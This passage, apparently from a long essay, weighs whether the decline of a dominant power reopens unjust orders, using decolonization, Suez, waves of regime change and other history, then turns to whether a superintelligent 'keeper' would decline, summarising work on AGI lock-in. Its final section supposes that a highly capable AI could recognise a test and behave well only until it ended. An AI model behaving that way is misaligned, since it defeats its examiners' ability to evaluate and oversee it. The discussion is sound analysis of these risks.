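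Strang infers that the causes were mainly external to each colony. That seems right, but it leaves room for causes inside the colonies. Cities, schools and newspapers were spreading in many colonies at once, which would also raise the rate by calendar year rather than by age. An influence external to one colony may also have started in another. Politicians in the Gold Coast, now Ghana, for example, borrowed some methods from the mass movement that Indian nationalists had spent decades building.

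Strang's conclusion allows for this second possibility. He finds that diffusion, the spread of decolonization within and between empires, helps explain why the rate shifted. The other two factors he names are the rise of anticolonial political discourse and the presence of a hegemonic power.

### Did a hegemon speed up decolonization?

The release-valve claim depends most on whether a hegemon speeds up or slows down decolonization. If the order as a whole kept the colonies dependent, they should have gained independence fastest when no state was strong enough to lead it. World-economy theorists, who study the world as a single capitalist system, predict that colonies gain independence faster when there is a strong hegemon.

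The sociologists Albert Bergesen and Ronald Schoenberg set out this view in *Long Waves of Colonial Expansion and Contraction, 1415–1969* (1980), using counts of the colonies that European states founded and lost. They found two long waves, each with a rise and a fall. They argue that colonial empires grow when several strong states compete and each wants to reserve markets and raw materials for itself. Empires shrink when one state leads, because trade can then flow without colonial rule.

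The twentieth century fits this pattern quite well. *Imperialism, Colonialism, and Decolonization*, an encyclopedia article, dates the second period of colonial expansion from about 1880, after an interval of British naval hegemony. As Britain's lead shrank, five European powers divided up most of Africa, south-east Asia and the Pacific within about thirty years. The second contraction came under American leadership.

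The first contraction fits less well. *Decolonizations, Colonizations, and More Decolonizations* (2022) places the first wave of decolonization in the Americas between the 1780s and the 1820s. The wave began with Britain's defeat, and much of it happened during the wars that decided whether Britain would lead. Boswell dates the maturity of British hegemony to 1850. By then the wave had been over for a generation, and Britain was adding the Punjab to its empire.

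Boswell adds the qualification that hegemons have backed decolonization except in their own colonies. He argues that the most productive country gains most from open trade, so it wants other empires' tariffs removed but has no such reason to open its own empire to competitors. British policy in the 1820s is a good example. In 1823 the foreign secretary, George Canning, obtained an assurance that France would not help Spain reconquer its American colonies, and Britain then recognised several of the new republics. British merchants were already selling large quantities of cotton cloth there. At the same time, the East India Company was fighting to extend its territory into Burma.

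The Philippines are an exception to Boswell's rule, though American companies kept special economic rights there after 1946. On the whole, the rule implies that a colony's prospects depended on who ruled it. A colony of a second-rank power had a possible ally in the hegemon, but a colony of the hegemon itself had no stronger state to turn to.

#### The statistical evidence

Boswell also ran a regression on annual data from 1500 to 1975 that tests whether decolonization predicts hegemony, not whether hegemons speed up decolonization. The outcome is an index that multiplies the concentration of sea power by a code for the phase of the hegemonic cycle. The code ranges from 0.1 when no state is hegemonic to 1 when a hegemony is mature. One predictor is the number of colonies that ended five years earlier, taken from Bergesen and Schoenberg's data.

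Each colony that ended was associated with a rise of 0.002 in the index five years later, and an association that large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.01). By this estimate, the independence of seventeen African countries in 1960 would alone predict a rise of only about 0.03. Boswell interprets the association to mean that the end of closed empires gives a hegemon more room to regulate world trade.

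The regression has a problem common to such long series. Naval strength changes slowly, so each year closely resembles the one before, and 474 yearly observations contain far less information than 474 independent ones would. Boswell's model explains 58 percent of the variation in the index before a correction for this resemblance and 3 percent after it. He argues that the true figure lies somewhere in between. The political scientist Patrick McGowan had already used Bergesen and Schoenberg's waves as a cautionary example in a 1985 reanalysis titled *Pitfalls and Promise in the Quantitative Study of the World-System*.

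Event-history studies follow each colony separately, which gives them many more events, but this does not solve the problem for hegemony. In any given year, the hegemon, or the lack of one, is the same for every colony. There have been only two or three hegemonies in five centuries, so even a study of hundreds of colonies has only two or three cases for testing the effect of hegemony. After 1945, American leadership also coincided with the founding of the United Nations, the Cold War, rapid economic growth and the exhaustion of the colonial powers. Because these conditions arrived together and only once, no statistical method can reliably separate their effects.

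The two kinds of decline are also connected, because any American rise reduced the British and French shares of world power. One has to look at particular decisions to find out what a strong hegemon did to a weakened colonial power.

### Suez, 1956

In July 1956 the Egyptian president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the company that ran the Suez Canal. The British government was its largest shareholder, and much of western Europe's oil came through the canal. Egypt had been formally independent since 1922, but the last British troops had left their canal base just weeks earlier. Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would invade Egypt and that Britain and France would then send troops to the canal, claiming to separate the combatants.

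Israel attacked on 29 October, and British and French paratroopers landed on 5 November. They were able to overcome the resistance they met. But investors had been selling the pound, and Britain was using up its dollar reserves to support it. The American government refused to help and made clear that it would block credit from the International Monetary Fund until Britain stopped fighting. It also withheld emergency oil supplies after the canal closed and Syrian saboteurs cut a pipeline. The United States had led the call for a ceasefire at the United Nations, and the Soviet Union had made vague threats of rocket attacks.

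Britain accepted a ceasefire on 6 November, when its troops were only partway down the canal. France had arranged its own IMF credit in October and wanted to keep fighting, but could not do so alone. In December, after Britain promised a full withdrawal, the IMF approved about $1.3 billion in credit for Britain.

In 1882, when an Egyptian army officer led a movement against foreign control, the Royal Navy bombarded Alexandria and the British army occupied the country, partly to protect the Suez Canal. France objected for years, but neither it nor any other country could threaten the pound. By 1956 Britain depended for money and oil on a stronger state, the United States, which disapproved of its attack on Egypt.

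Suez therefore supports the release-valve claim about the colonial power, because a Britain with ample reserves could probably have ignored American objections. But it contradicts the claim about the hegemon, because the American government could end the invasion in days only because it was strong. If Britain and the United States had both been weak in 1956, the British and French armies might well have kept the canal.

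Suez is a poor choice as the turning point of decolonization, however. Britain had announced the date of Ghana's independence in September 1956, before the invasion, and had already agreed that Malaya would become independent in 1957. France went on fighting in Algeria until 1962.

### When the hegemon helped the colonial power

Seven years before Suez, the United States had put similar pressure on the Netherlands. Dutch troops were trying to retake Indonesia, whose leaders had declared independence in 1945. American officials at first tolerated this. They changed course after the Indonesian republic put down a communist revolt in 1948, which convinced them that it could be a reliable Cold War partner. They then threatened to cut the aid helping to rebuild the Dutch economy, and the Netherlands recognised Indonesia's independence at the end of 1949.

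In Indochina the independence movement was communist, so the same reasoning led the United States to the opposite policy. By 1954 it was paying most of the cost of France's war there. The United States also needed its air base in the Portuguese Azores. President John F. Kennedy's government voted against Portugal over Angola at the United Nations in 1961, but softened its position as the lease on the base came up for renewal. Portugal fought on until April 1974, when army officers tired of the colonial wars overthrew the dictatorship in Lisbon.

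In December 1960 the United Nations General Assembly declared that all peoples had a right to self-determination and that a lack of preparation must never be an excuse for delaying independence. No country voted against the declaration, but nine abstained, including Britain, France, Portugal and the United States.

Boswell's rule therefore describes a tendency that other interests could easily override. The United States often wanted open markets, but it wanted reliable allies and military bases more. It could reopen a settlement that a weaker state upheld, or give that state the means to keep it. *Rethinking the End of Empire* makes this interaction central to its account of how nation-states replaced empires, and emphasizes the link between great powers and self-interested local elites. On that view, a movement's chances depended partly on whether its leaders could make themselves useful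 to a great power.

### Explanations that do not depend on decline

#### Falling returns

Colonial empires may have ended because they stopped being profitable. The shift from land to industry that Gilpin described made colonies less valuable, since a country that could buy rubber and copper on the world market had less reason to govern the places that produced them. Colonies also became harder to hold. Steamships and machine guns had once given small European forces a huge advantage, but the people they were trying to control later obtained modern weapons too.

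Boswell thinks that after 1945 the colonial powers probably spent more on administration and defence in their colonies than they gained from trading on unequal terms. Much of the cost came from colonial resistance. In January 1957, just after the Suez crisis, the British prime minister Harold Macmillan asked for a kind of profit-and-loss account of the colonies. His officials reported that the economic arguments for keeping and leaving them were fairly evenly balanced, which suggests that Britain did not decide the matter on economic grounds alone.

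Like Eric Williams's account of abolition, this explanation concerns the settlement's value rather than its guarantor's power. It fits some cases poorly. Engineers struck oil in the Algerian Sahara in 1956, so Algeria was becoming more valuable as France was deciding to leave, although the peace agreement did protect French oil interests. Portugal, the poorest of the colonial powers, kept its African empire longest. Supporters of the economic explanation can argue that an underdeveloped economy gained more from captive markets, but Portugal was also a dictatorship, which suggests a political explanation.

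#### Citizenship at home

In *From Dependency to Sovereignty*, a 1990 article covering the years 1870 to 1987, Strang argued that colonial powers with broad citizenship at home were more likely to lose their colonies. He developed the argument in a 1994 chapter, *British and French political institutions and the patterning of decolonization*, which applies event-history analysis to the two largest empires. As voting and welfare rights grew in Europe, the gap between citizens and colonial subjects widened. Educated people in the colonies learned the political ideas that justified those rights and claimed the same rights for themselves. European governments would not grant the colonised full membership, but they found it distasteful to crush movements that appealed to European principles.

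The French case shows the first half of this dilemma. The constitution of 1946 gave people in the colonies a form of French citizenship. African trade unions then demanded the same wages and family allowances as French workers, and often won concessions. Giving every African citizen what a citizen in Paris received would have been enormously expensive. In 1956 France transferred much of the responsibility for budgets to elected governments in the African territories, and the unions had to make their demands to African ministers.

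The second half of the dilemma is less convincing. Democratic France fought a brutal war in Algeria for almost eight years, and Britain held tens of thousands of Kenyans in camps without trial in the 1950s. Democracies could clearly bear to crush such movements for some time. It is also hard to say why France, which was already a democracy with colonies in 1900, would have felt the contradiction so much more strongly in 1960. Part of the answer must be that by then more colonial subjects were organising to point it out.

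#### Ethical argument

In *Argument and Change in World Politics* (2002), the political scientist Neta Crawford examines five centuries of debate about conquest and colonial rule, and argues that ethical arguments helped end colonialism by changing what people regarded as normal. Critics first attacked particular practices, such as slavery and forced labour. Governments answered that colonial rule benefited the governed, which gave later critics a standard by which to judge it. After 1919 the League of Nations required the states that took over German and Ottoman territories to report on how they governed them, and colonial powers increasingly had to justify colonial rule, which had once been taken for granted.

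One objection is that Europeans had heard moral criticism of empire since the sixteenth century and had gone on conquering, so something other than the arguments must have changed. In Crawford's account, each reform made the next demand easier to defend, which partly answers the objection. Even so, it is hard to measure how much difference an argument made when financial and military pressure also favored withdrawal. The best evidence would be a colony that its rulers gave up even though it was cheap to hold, useful and free of unrest. Many small island colonies came close to this in the 1960s and 1970s, once the principle of self-determination had become general.

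#### What anticolonial movements wanted

The political theorist Adom Getachew studies African and Caribbean leaders in *Worldmaking after Empire* (2019), including Kwame Nkrumah of Ghana, Eric Williams of Trinidad and Julius Nyerere of Tanzania. In her account, they wanted to remake the whole international order because a small, poor state could be independent in law and still depend on others for its income. They sought to make self-determination a legal right at the United Nations and tried to build federations in West Africa and the Caribbean. In the 1970s they campaigned for a New International Economic Order, which would have given poor countries better prices and more control over foreign companies.

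Cooper finds similar ambitions in French Africa, where most political leaders hoped to turn the empire into a federation or confederation of equals. Others worked for pan-African, pan-Arab or communist unions across colonial borders. He concludes that colonial rule collapsed because several trajectories overlapped, and that activists and imperial governments kept changing their aims in response to each other.

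This history matters for the release-valve claim because a guarantor's weakness cannot explain what replaced its rule. The colonial powers' retreat made both federations and separate states possible. The Caribbean federation lasted only from 1958 to 1962, and Ghana's union with Guinea and Mali was never more than a loose alliance.

The results also differed according to who upheld the settlement. Colonial status depended on Britain, France and a few other states in decline, and it disappeared almost everywhere. The rules of world trade and finance depended mostly on the United States. In 1974 the General Assembly adopted the declaration on a New International Economic Order, but the United States and other rich countries opposed its main demands and put few of them into practice. Boswell dates the start of American hegemonic decline to that same year. If so, the start of decline brought little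 revision of the hegemon's own rules, though the United States still had a very large lead.

### What changed at independence

Independence ended foreign rule in law, but it did not necessarily change how people lived. *What Were the Political Effects of Decolonization?* (Lee and Paine, 2017) compares former western European colonies before and after they became independent between 1945 and 1989, using data from 1941 onwards on democracy, internal war, government revenue and income. The democracy scores come from the Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem) project, which rates both countries and colonies from 0 to 1.

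The average democracy score was 0.151 five years before independence and 0.295 at independence. Ten years later it had fallen to 0.276. Most of the gain therefore came while the colonial power was still formally in charge.

Their statistical model can be written as:

*D*(this year) = α × *D*(last year) + β₁ × autonomy + β₂ × independence + territory effect + year effect

*D* is the democracy score. Autonomy equals 1 in years when local leaders ran internal affairs and the colonial power kept only defence and foreign policy, as in Ghana from 1954 to 1957. The territory effect removes lasting differences between places, and the year effect removes worldwide trends. The estimate of β₁ is 0.031, which is the increase in the score from one year of autonomy. Part of each year's increase carries over to the next, so the long-run effect is β₁/(1 − α), or about 0.33, which implies an α of roughly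 0.91. Three years of autonomy would add about 0.08, and ten years about 0.2. Most colonies were autonomous too briefly to get the full effect.

The result was similar for British and other colonies, for colonies inside and outside sub-Saharan Africa, and for those with long and short colonial histories. It also held for small colonies that became independent largely because a bigger neighbour did. This makes it less likely that colonial powers simply released territories that were already becoming democratic.

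Internal war, revenue and income showed no systematic change at independence, and on average revenue and income kept growing. The estimates are fairly imprecise, especially for war, so the study cannot rule out moderate effects in either direction. It also compares each territory only with its own colonial past, so it cannot measure the long-run effects of colonial rule.

Because the gain in democracy came early, most of the political change had already happened by independence. The revision should therefore be dated to when the colonial government agreed to hold elections through which it expected to lose power. Lee and Paine note that Britain in particular wanted an honourable exit. But strikes, boycotts and riots often came before such decisions, as in the Gold Coast in 1948, and one cannot tell from a democracy score whether officials offered elections or gave in to demands for them.

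In many countries the gains did not last. Lee and Paine (2024), in *Colonial Origins of Democracy and Dictatorship*, count India and Jamaica among the few long-lasting democracies to come out of the empires. In Uganda and Malaysia, coups or the ruling party's growing control soon ended the competition that existed at independence. Countries such as Angola and Niger were already authoritarian when they became independent.

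## Whether reopened orders become more just

Revising an unjust order helps the people it wronged only if they gain more say over their government or better protection for their basic interests. Angola and India both stopped being colonies, but only Indians could vote their new rulers out of office. Even a revision that helps the people wronged by the old order may wrong others. Poland's restoration in 1918 freed Poles from three empires, but the new state defeated the Ukrainians of eastern Galicia, who wanted a state of their own, and ruled them for the next twenty years. The order as a whole becomes more just only if the gains outweigh new wrongs like this.

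### Which governments spread after a shift in power

Some of the broadest evidence comes from Seva Gunitsky's *Aftershocks* (2017), a book on waves of regime change. Gunitsky defines a hegemonic shock as a moment when a great power suddenly rises or declines, and he counts four in the twentieth century: the First World War, the Great Depression, the Second World War and the Soviet collapse. The slow decline that Gilpin described would not count as a shock unless it ended abruptly.

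Gunitsky thinks shocks change governments in other countries through coercion, inducement and emulation. A great power that has just won can occupy other countries more easily and with less objection than usual, so it is more likely to impose its own system, as the Soviet Union did in eastern Europe after 1945. It can also induce change through expanding trade and aid, which give more influence to people abroad who favour its system, while a declining power's clients lose its backing. When Soviet patronage ended in the early 1990s, many African dictators found it harder to hold on to power.

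Countries emulate others because a crisis reveals which systems cope well under strain. Many people blamed the Depression on the American system, and when Germany recovered from it quickly in the 1930s, fascism gained admirers abroad.

An unfair system can spread in any of these ways as long as it belongs to a power that is winning.

| Shock | Main gainers | What spread | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
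| First World War | United States | Democracy | Most of Europe's new democracies had fallen by 1939 |
| Great Depression | Nazi Germany | Fascism | The Allies destroyed the main fascist regimes by 1945 |
| Second World War | United States and Soviet Union | Democracy and communism | Democracy lasted in western Europe and Japan, and force upheld communism in eastern Europe until 1989 |
| Soviet collapse | United States | Democracy | Democracy lasted in much of eastern Europe but often gave way in Africa |

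Gunitsky tested the pattern statistically in an earlier article, *From Shocks to Waves* (2014), which covers the whole twentieth century. He took each country's yearly score on Polity IV, which runs from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy), and checked whether scores rose after the United States gained power relative to the other leading states. His models control for factors including a country's income, its political history and the number of democracies among its neighbours.

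The article's online appendix, *Robustness Checks*, gives a coefficient of 2.561 for the previous year's change in the American share of power. A rise of ten percentage points in one year would therefore go with scores about a quarter of a point higher the year after. For the average change over five years, the coefficient is 16.86, so the same ten points spread evenly over five years would go with an increase of about a third of a point. This is an average over all countries, so a small increase can reflect a large change in a few of them. The average would rise by a third of a point if one country in thirty rose ten points, half the length of the scale, and the rest stayed where they were.

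Gains in power by dictatorships were associated with less democracy. In models that compare each country with itself over time, again using five-year averages, the coefficient is 11.7 for the United States, −23.7 for the Soviet Union and −31.1 for Nazi Germany. The German estimate is shaky. It rests on 521 observations and is about 2.5 times its standard error, slightly short of the 1 percent significance level reported in the appendix. It is not significant in another version that uses one-year changes and includes each country's previous score. Because the outcome is a democracy score, these models can show whether democracy retreated as Germany rose, but they do not distinguish fascist states from other dictatorships.

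All the estimates rest on only four shocks, despite more than 7,000 observations, because American power in a given year is the same for every country. This is a bigger problem, and it also limits the studies of hegemony and decolonization. The appendix adjusts for the similarity of one country's scores from year to year, but apparently not for many countries reacting to the same event at once, so the results are probably less certain than they look. Much of the argument therefore has to rest on the historical evidence for each shock.

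### Why democratic waves roll back

When the model includes each country's previous score, about 90 percent of a score carries over from one year to the next, so half the effect of a single jump in American power would disappear within six or seven years. The model's form guarantees some fading, but real democratic waves have faded too. Gunitsky (2014), in *From the Spring of Nations to the Arab Spring*, argues that no wave has kept all its early gains.

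Iran had one of the shortest openings. In 1905 Russia lost a war with Japan and faced a revolution at home. The following year, Iranian protesters demanded a constitution. The shah asked Russia for help, but the tsar's government was too weak to send any, and the protesters won. Britain had helped them by letting activists hold a sit-in at its Tehran embassy. By 1907 Russia was confident enough to back the monarchy and the landowners again, and Britain had lost its enthusiasm for the protesters' cause. That year the two powers divided Iran into zones of influence. In 1908 a brigade under Russian officers shelled the Iranian parliament.

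Gunitsky describes four processes that reverse such gains. One is that the outside support a shift in power provides tends to be brief. After the Cold War, Western governments no longer needed anti-communist dictators in Africa and made aid depend on elections, but within a few years they had other priorities. The coalitions that overthrow a government also tend to break up once they have to agree on taxes and wages. In Iran, the alliance behind the constitution split along its members' separate interests, which made it easier for the monarchy to return.

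Surviving autocrats learn from each other's mistakes. After Kenneth Kaunda lost Zambia's election in 1991, other African presidents began advising one another on how to hold elections without losing them. Reformers learn as well, but a dramatic success in a neighboring country can make them so hopeful that they attempt a transition where it has little chance.

Gunitsky calls the result "democratic overstretch" and compares it to a stock market bubble. For a year or two after a shock, outside pressure is strong enough to produce elections almost anywhere, including places with no organised groups able to defend them later.

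This account supports part of the release-valve claim. *Democratic Waves in Historical Perspective* (2018), Gunitsky's later survey of thirteen waves, separates those that began with a shift in great-power rank from those that spread between neighbours without one. The second kind includes the revolutions of 1848 and the Arab Spring of 2011, so people do not always wait for a power to fall before they revolt. But he finds that revolts without such a shift are more likely to fail at the start, because nothing has weakened the old rulers or their foreign protectors. After a shift, the old regime usually falls, and the failures come later.

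Independence movements have benefited less from shocks. *Hegemonic shocks and patterns of secession* (Suh, Griffiths and Gunitsky, 2025) covers secessionist movements between 1900 and 2011. Attempts to secede came in bursts after great-power shocks, but they were no more likely to succeed than attempts at other times. Many of the states that secessionists wanted to leave were only temporarily weak.

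In the roundtable by Hyde and colleagues, Gunitsky says that his account of rollback does not apply to the fascist and communist waves, because outsiders overturned the fascist regimes and force upheld the communist ones. Lascurettes doubts that democracy is a special case, since most of the four processes could wear down any kind of regime. The difference still matters for justice, because a revision that gives people a say lasts only if they can keep it after foreign help has gone, while one that takes their say away can last as long as somebody will pay soldiers to uphold it.

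### War on the way from empire to nation-state

Revising an order can also kill a great many people. In *From Empire to Nation-State* (2006), the sociologists Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min studied where and when wars broke out between 1816 and 2001. Earlier data sets mostly followed independent states, which left out much of the fighting in colonies. Wimmer and Min instead divided the world into about 150 fixed territories, based on modern borders, and assigned 484 wars to the territories where they were fought.

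They then aligned each territory's history on the year it became a nation-state, meaning a state whose rulers claim to govern in the name of a nation. Wars were roughly twice as likely to break out in the years around that date as in calmer periods. The pattern held when they controlled for other predictors of war, such as poverty. The rate of war had also risen when empires first absorbed territories, so some of the violence came from creating the old order.

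They attribute the second peak to conflict over who counts as the nation. An emperor could rule many peoples without claiming to belong to any of them. A government that rules for "the people" has a reason to favour the largest ethnic group, and the others have a reason to resist. Neighbouring states may then step in to protect people they regard as their own. When Britain left India in 1947, partition into India and Pakistan drove more than ten million people from their homes and killed hundreds of thousands. Within months, the two new states were fighting over Kashmir. Britain had little ability or wish to stop any of this, as is common when a guarantor leaves because it is weak.

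These findings may be consistent with those of Lee and Paine, who found no systematic change in internal war when colonies became independent. If fighting rises before independence and falls some time after it, the years on either side of independence can have similar levels of fighting. Lee and Paine also covered a shorter period and fewer empires.

A count of wars does not measure injustice. The total includes both Algeria's war of independence, which was an attempt to end an unjust settlement, and a new government's massacre of a minority, which may begin another. Wimmer and Min do establish that a change of order is itself dangerous, even for people who end up better off.

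### Who got to write the new rules

#### Sparta replaces Athens

Athens led an alliance of Aegean cities that began as a defence against Persia and became an empire. Athens collected tribute from its subjects and put down revolts. In 416 BC, after the island of Melos refused to submit, the Athenians killed its men and enslaved its women and children. Sparta had gone to war promising to free the Greeks. When Athens lost a large fleet and army in Sicily in 413, many of its subjects rebelled.

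Sparta needed money for a fleet and got it from the king of Persia by recognising his claim to the Greek cities of Asia Minor. Athens surrendered in 404 BC. Xenophon writes that the victors pulled down its walls to the music of flute-girls, believing that Greece was free from that day.

After Sparta defeated Athens, the Spartan admiral Lysander handed many cities to boards of ten men, chosen from his own supporters, and often added a Spartan governor and garrison. Sparta also collected tribute. Athens had frequently backed democracies in its subject cities, so the poorer citizens there lost the say in government they had under the empire. In Athens itself, a group of thirty men took power and, by ancient accounts, killed about 1,500 people in less than a year.

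The worst of this was brief. The Spartan government soon stopped supporting the boards of ten, and the Athenians restored their democracy in 403. But in 386 Sparta accepted a peace that gave the Greek cities of Asia Minor to Persia. Athens's decline had reopened the order, and Sparta and Persia decided what would replace it.

#### Japan's proposal of 1919

When the peace conference met in Paris in 1919, four empires had collapsed and Japan had joined the leading powers. The Japanese delegation asked the commission drafting the League of Nations covenant to include a statement on racial equality. The proposal's mild final version would have had the preamble endorse the equality of nations and the just treatment of their nationals.

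On 11 April, eleven of the seventeen votes were in favour of the amendment. President Woodrow Wilson, who was chairing, ruled that it could not pass because of the strong objections to it. The fiercest opponent was William Hughes, the prime minister of Australia, who wanted to protect his country's ban on non-white immigration, and Britain's delegates would not oppose him. Wilson needed British support for the League and also had to consider opposition to Asian immigration in the western United States.

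Japan itself wanted only equal rank and better treatment for Japanese emigrants in countries such as the United States. The amendment would not have protected Koreans from Japan, whose forces in Korea were, in the same weeks, suppressing mass demonstrations for independence and killing protesters.

The Paris Peace Conference gave Japan the rights that Germany had held in the Chinese province of Shandong, over China's protests. Japan was strong enough to take over a defeated empire's privilege, but even as one of the five main powers at the conference, it could not establish the principle of racial equality, which might also have helped people in other powers' colonies. The colonised peoples who sent petitions to Paris had no vote on the commission that considered Japan's proposal.

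#### The revision of Versailles

Germans had no part in drafting the Treaty of Versailles, and some of their complaints had merit. The Allies had praised national self-determination, yet they forbade Austria to unite with Germany and left about three million German speakers in Czechoslovakia. But Germans kept an independent state and governed themselves, so most of the treaty does not fit well with the working definition of an unjust settlement.

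Germany's elected governments won some changes by negotiation. The last Allied troops left the Rhineland in 1930, five years early, and an agreement in 1932 effectively ended reparations. Hitler, who took power in 1933, got far more. He reintroduced conscription in 1935 and sent troops into the demilitarised Rhineland in 1936. In 1938 he annexed Austria and then the German-speaking border regions of Czechoslovakia, which Britain and France granted him at Munich.

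Many Germans in those regions welcomed the change, but for other people it was a catastrophe. Austrian Nazis began attacking and robbing Jews as soon as German troops arrived. In March 1939 Germany occupied the rest of the Czech lands, which had had a democratic government until the year before. The guarantors of Versailles had weakened, or at least had lost confidence that they could enforce it, and the revision that followed left millions of people under a much worse settlement than the one it replaced. The revision also fits the timing problem Carr described, since the largest concessions came only after Germany had begun to rearm.

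### When the rising power likes the old rules

A reopened order may also change very little. An essay in Russia in Global Affairs argues that rising powers are often content with the existing rules because they have done better under them than most states. A great war would put those gains at risk. A state that expects to be stronger in ten years can postpone its demands, and is more likely to press them when its growth slows. Higher rank also brings duties that cost money, such as lending in a crisis. The United States avoided those duties for a long time after it became the strongest state in the world.

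The essay notes that when Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa agreed to set up a development bank in July 2014, China had less voting power in the International Monetary Fund than Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg combined. These states wanted representation in keeping with their size, and they could found their own bank without overthrowing anything. The essay argues that emerging powers other than Russia mostly defend existing security rules, but Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 shows how much one exception can matter. The essay also distinguishes states with limited aims from those that want to destroy the order, though it was hard to tell which kind Germany was until the late 1930s.

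A rising power that is satisfied with the existing order does little to help people living under an unjust settlement. Britain left most of the older colonial empires in place when it replaced the Dutch as the leading power. The essay also argues that newly established hegemons are the states best placed, and most motivated, to rewrite the rules. If that is right, an order may open to change when its guarantor weakens, but another, stronger state determines what the change will be.

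### What weaker parties can gain

Weaker parties sometimes do well when strong states compete for their support. According to *How Hegemonic Orders Unravel*, a dominant power has to bargain harder with weaker states when it loses its "patronage monopoly", its position as the only source of aid and protection.

The Aegean cities eventually benefited in this way. In 377 BC Athens wanted allies against Sparta, but many of its former subjects had good reason to distrust it. It therefore decreed that any city that joined could keep its own constitution and would be free of Athenian garrisons, governors and tribute. Athens did not fully honor the spirit of these promises, but when several important allies revolted twenty years later, it failed to subdue them. The decline of Athens and then of Sparta had left those cities with better terms than they had under either empire at its height.

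This bargaining power belongs to whoever negotiates, which is usually a government. Gunitsky notes that African autocrats used superpower rivalry during the Cold War to resist demands for reform. The end of that rivalry weakened the autocrats and, for a few years, helped the people they ruled. Competition between great powers can therefore free a state from outside control while making life worse for its citizens.

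Some of the gains have been general and long-lasting. The best example is the norm against colonial rule. The main colonial powers would not vote for the General Assembly's 1960 declaration, but few governments would now defend colonial rule openly. In October 2022, after Russia claimed to annex four regions of Ukraine, the Assembly condemned the claim by 143 votes to 5. The vote did not make Russia withdraw, and Morocco has held most of Western Sahara for decades despite similar objections. Still, most powers today will not recognise a conqueror's gains, as they could have been expected to do in 1900.

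The United Nations Charter of 1945 included the principle of racial equality that Japan had failed to establish in 1919, calling for respect for human rights "without distinction as to race". Japan was losing the war and had no part in writing the Charter. Revulsion at Nazi racial policy and pressure from smaller states helped secure the wording, and colonial governments signed without expecting to give up their colonies.

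### Which way revision leans

There is a good argument that revising an unjust order will tend to help the people it wronged, even if the powerful care nothing for them. People who are already denied a say and their basic interests have much more to gain than to lose, so even a random change would probably help them. This is plausible for the Messenian helots and most colonial subjects, but less so for the poorer citizens of the Aegean cities, whom the Athenian empire had partly protected. Reopening an order may also expose its decent settlements to revision, and the argument does not apply to Czechs or Austrian Jews, whose position the old order had made fairly secure.

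Decolonization is the best evidence that reopened orders tend to become more just, because of its scale. Hundreds of millions of people gained a state legally equal to those of their former rulers, and almost none of those states has become a colony again. But this happened under a strong hegemon and alongside a change in what most people regarded as acceptable, so decline alone does not explain the result.

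The other evidence is mixed. In *Shock to the System*, Miller examined 139 democratic transitions since 1800 and found that more than nine in ten either followed a major violent shock or occurred under an established ruling party that later regained power in elections. One of the shocks he lists is the withdrawal of an autocratic hegemon, which fits eastern Europe in 1989. The result may depend on what kind of power withdraws, since central Europe became less free when Britain and France lost influence there in the 1930s.

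Nobody seems to have taken a representative sample of unjust settlements and recorded whether the people under them were better off twenty years after a revision. Researchers use democracy scores and war counts instead, and historians tend to choose memorable cases. The available evidence suggests that a guarantor's decline makes change more likely, but not consistently for better or worse. The improvements that lasted were mostly those that gave the wronged people some means of defending their gains. The Messenians had a walled city and an army, and the former colonies had governments and a majority in the UN General Assembly. The Iranians of 1906 had a parliament but no force that could protect it from Russia.

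## Whether a superintelligent keeper would decline

According to the argument from decline, a superintelligent keeper would not weaken. Whether that is true depends on which causes of decline in states would also affect a keeper, and on whether a keeper could fail in ways that states did not.

### What lock-in means

*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the fullest case that an AI institution could last. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and much less afterwards, because far fewer outcomes remain realistically possible. Examples include human extinction, and many independent groups leaving for space in different directions, if this made coordination between them impossible forever.

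The philosopher Toby Ord instead describes lock-in as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future are almost impossible to change. Finnveden and colleagues avoid this wording because it depends on whose abilities count. Suppose a keeper could easily redraw a border, but its builders designed the keeper never to want to. The keeper is able to change the border, but a well-informed observer would expect the border to stay where it is, so the border is locked in under the definition based on uncertainty.

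This definition covers bad features as well as good ones, such as a permanent ban on slavery. An institution can also be stable against some pressures and open to others. It might withstand any invasion or coup and still change its rules whenever its citizens vote to. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that the definition fails to distinguish a rash decision to freeze one person's current opinions from a careful choice by a society that remains willing to change its mind.

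### The case for an institution that lasts

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Finnveden and colleagues assume AGI exists and ask what people could build with it. They do not assume superintelligence, nor do they claim that a lasting institution would be possible as soon as AGI arrived or that anyone would choose to build one.

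Such an institution would need a record of its purpose that did not degrade. Written constitutions can survive for centuries, but nobody can ask their drafters about cases they did not foresee. With AGI, the drafters could discuss a wide range of borderline cases with a digital mind, then store it along with the text. Later generations could start up the same mind and ask it about new cases.

Small hardware faults are easy to deal with. Suppose each stored copy of a bit has an independent 1 percent chance of flipping between inspections. If a computer keeps three copies and restores the majority version at each inspection, the chance of losing the original value falls to about 0.03 percent. With five copies it is about 0.001 percent. The same method protects computation. Several machines perform each step, and the most common answer goes on to the next step. The number of machines needed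 per step grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a million steps to a trillion roughly doubles it.

It is fair to assume that small faults affect each copy independently, but a meteorite would destroy every copy on the computer it hit. The institution would therefore spread copies around the world and replace any that it lost. Only a global catastrophe or a deliberate attack could then erase them all.

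Ord puts the existential risk from natural disasters at about 1 in 10,000 per century. If that rate stayed constant, a civilisation would have about a 37 percent chance of lasting a million years. But the estimate is for humans, who catch diseases and would starve if dust from an asteroid impact or a supervolcano blocked the sun. Machines would not catch diseases, and they could run on nuclear power or several years of stored energy.

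The institution would also have to keep acting on its stored purpose. Past regimes had to rely on officials and soldiers with their own ambitions. AI systems could replace them if developers knew how to align AI, which means making it reliably pursue the goals they intend. Finnveden and colleagues say that nobody has solved this problem, but they think it would be easier for a dominant institution. Such an institution would need only human-level systems, could spend heavily on testing them, and could ban rival AIs so that its own would not have to be the most efficient.

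That last advantage does not apply to the keeper, which is superintelligent by definition. Many of the proposed tests need examiners at least as competent as the system they test. A far more capable system might recognise a test and behave well only until it was over. Finnveden and colleagues suggest making each new system only slightly stronger than its examiners and having several of them check its decisions, but they present this as a hope. Their case is therefore stronger for a keeper made up of many human-level systems than for one that no examiner could understand.

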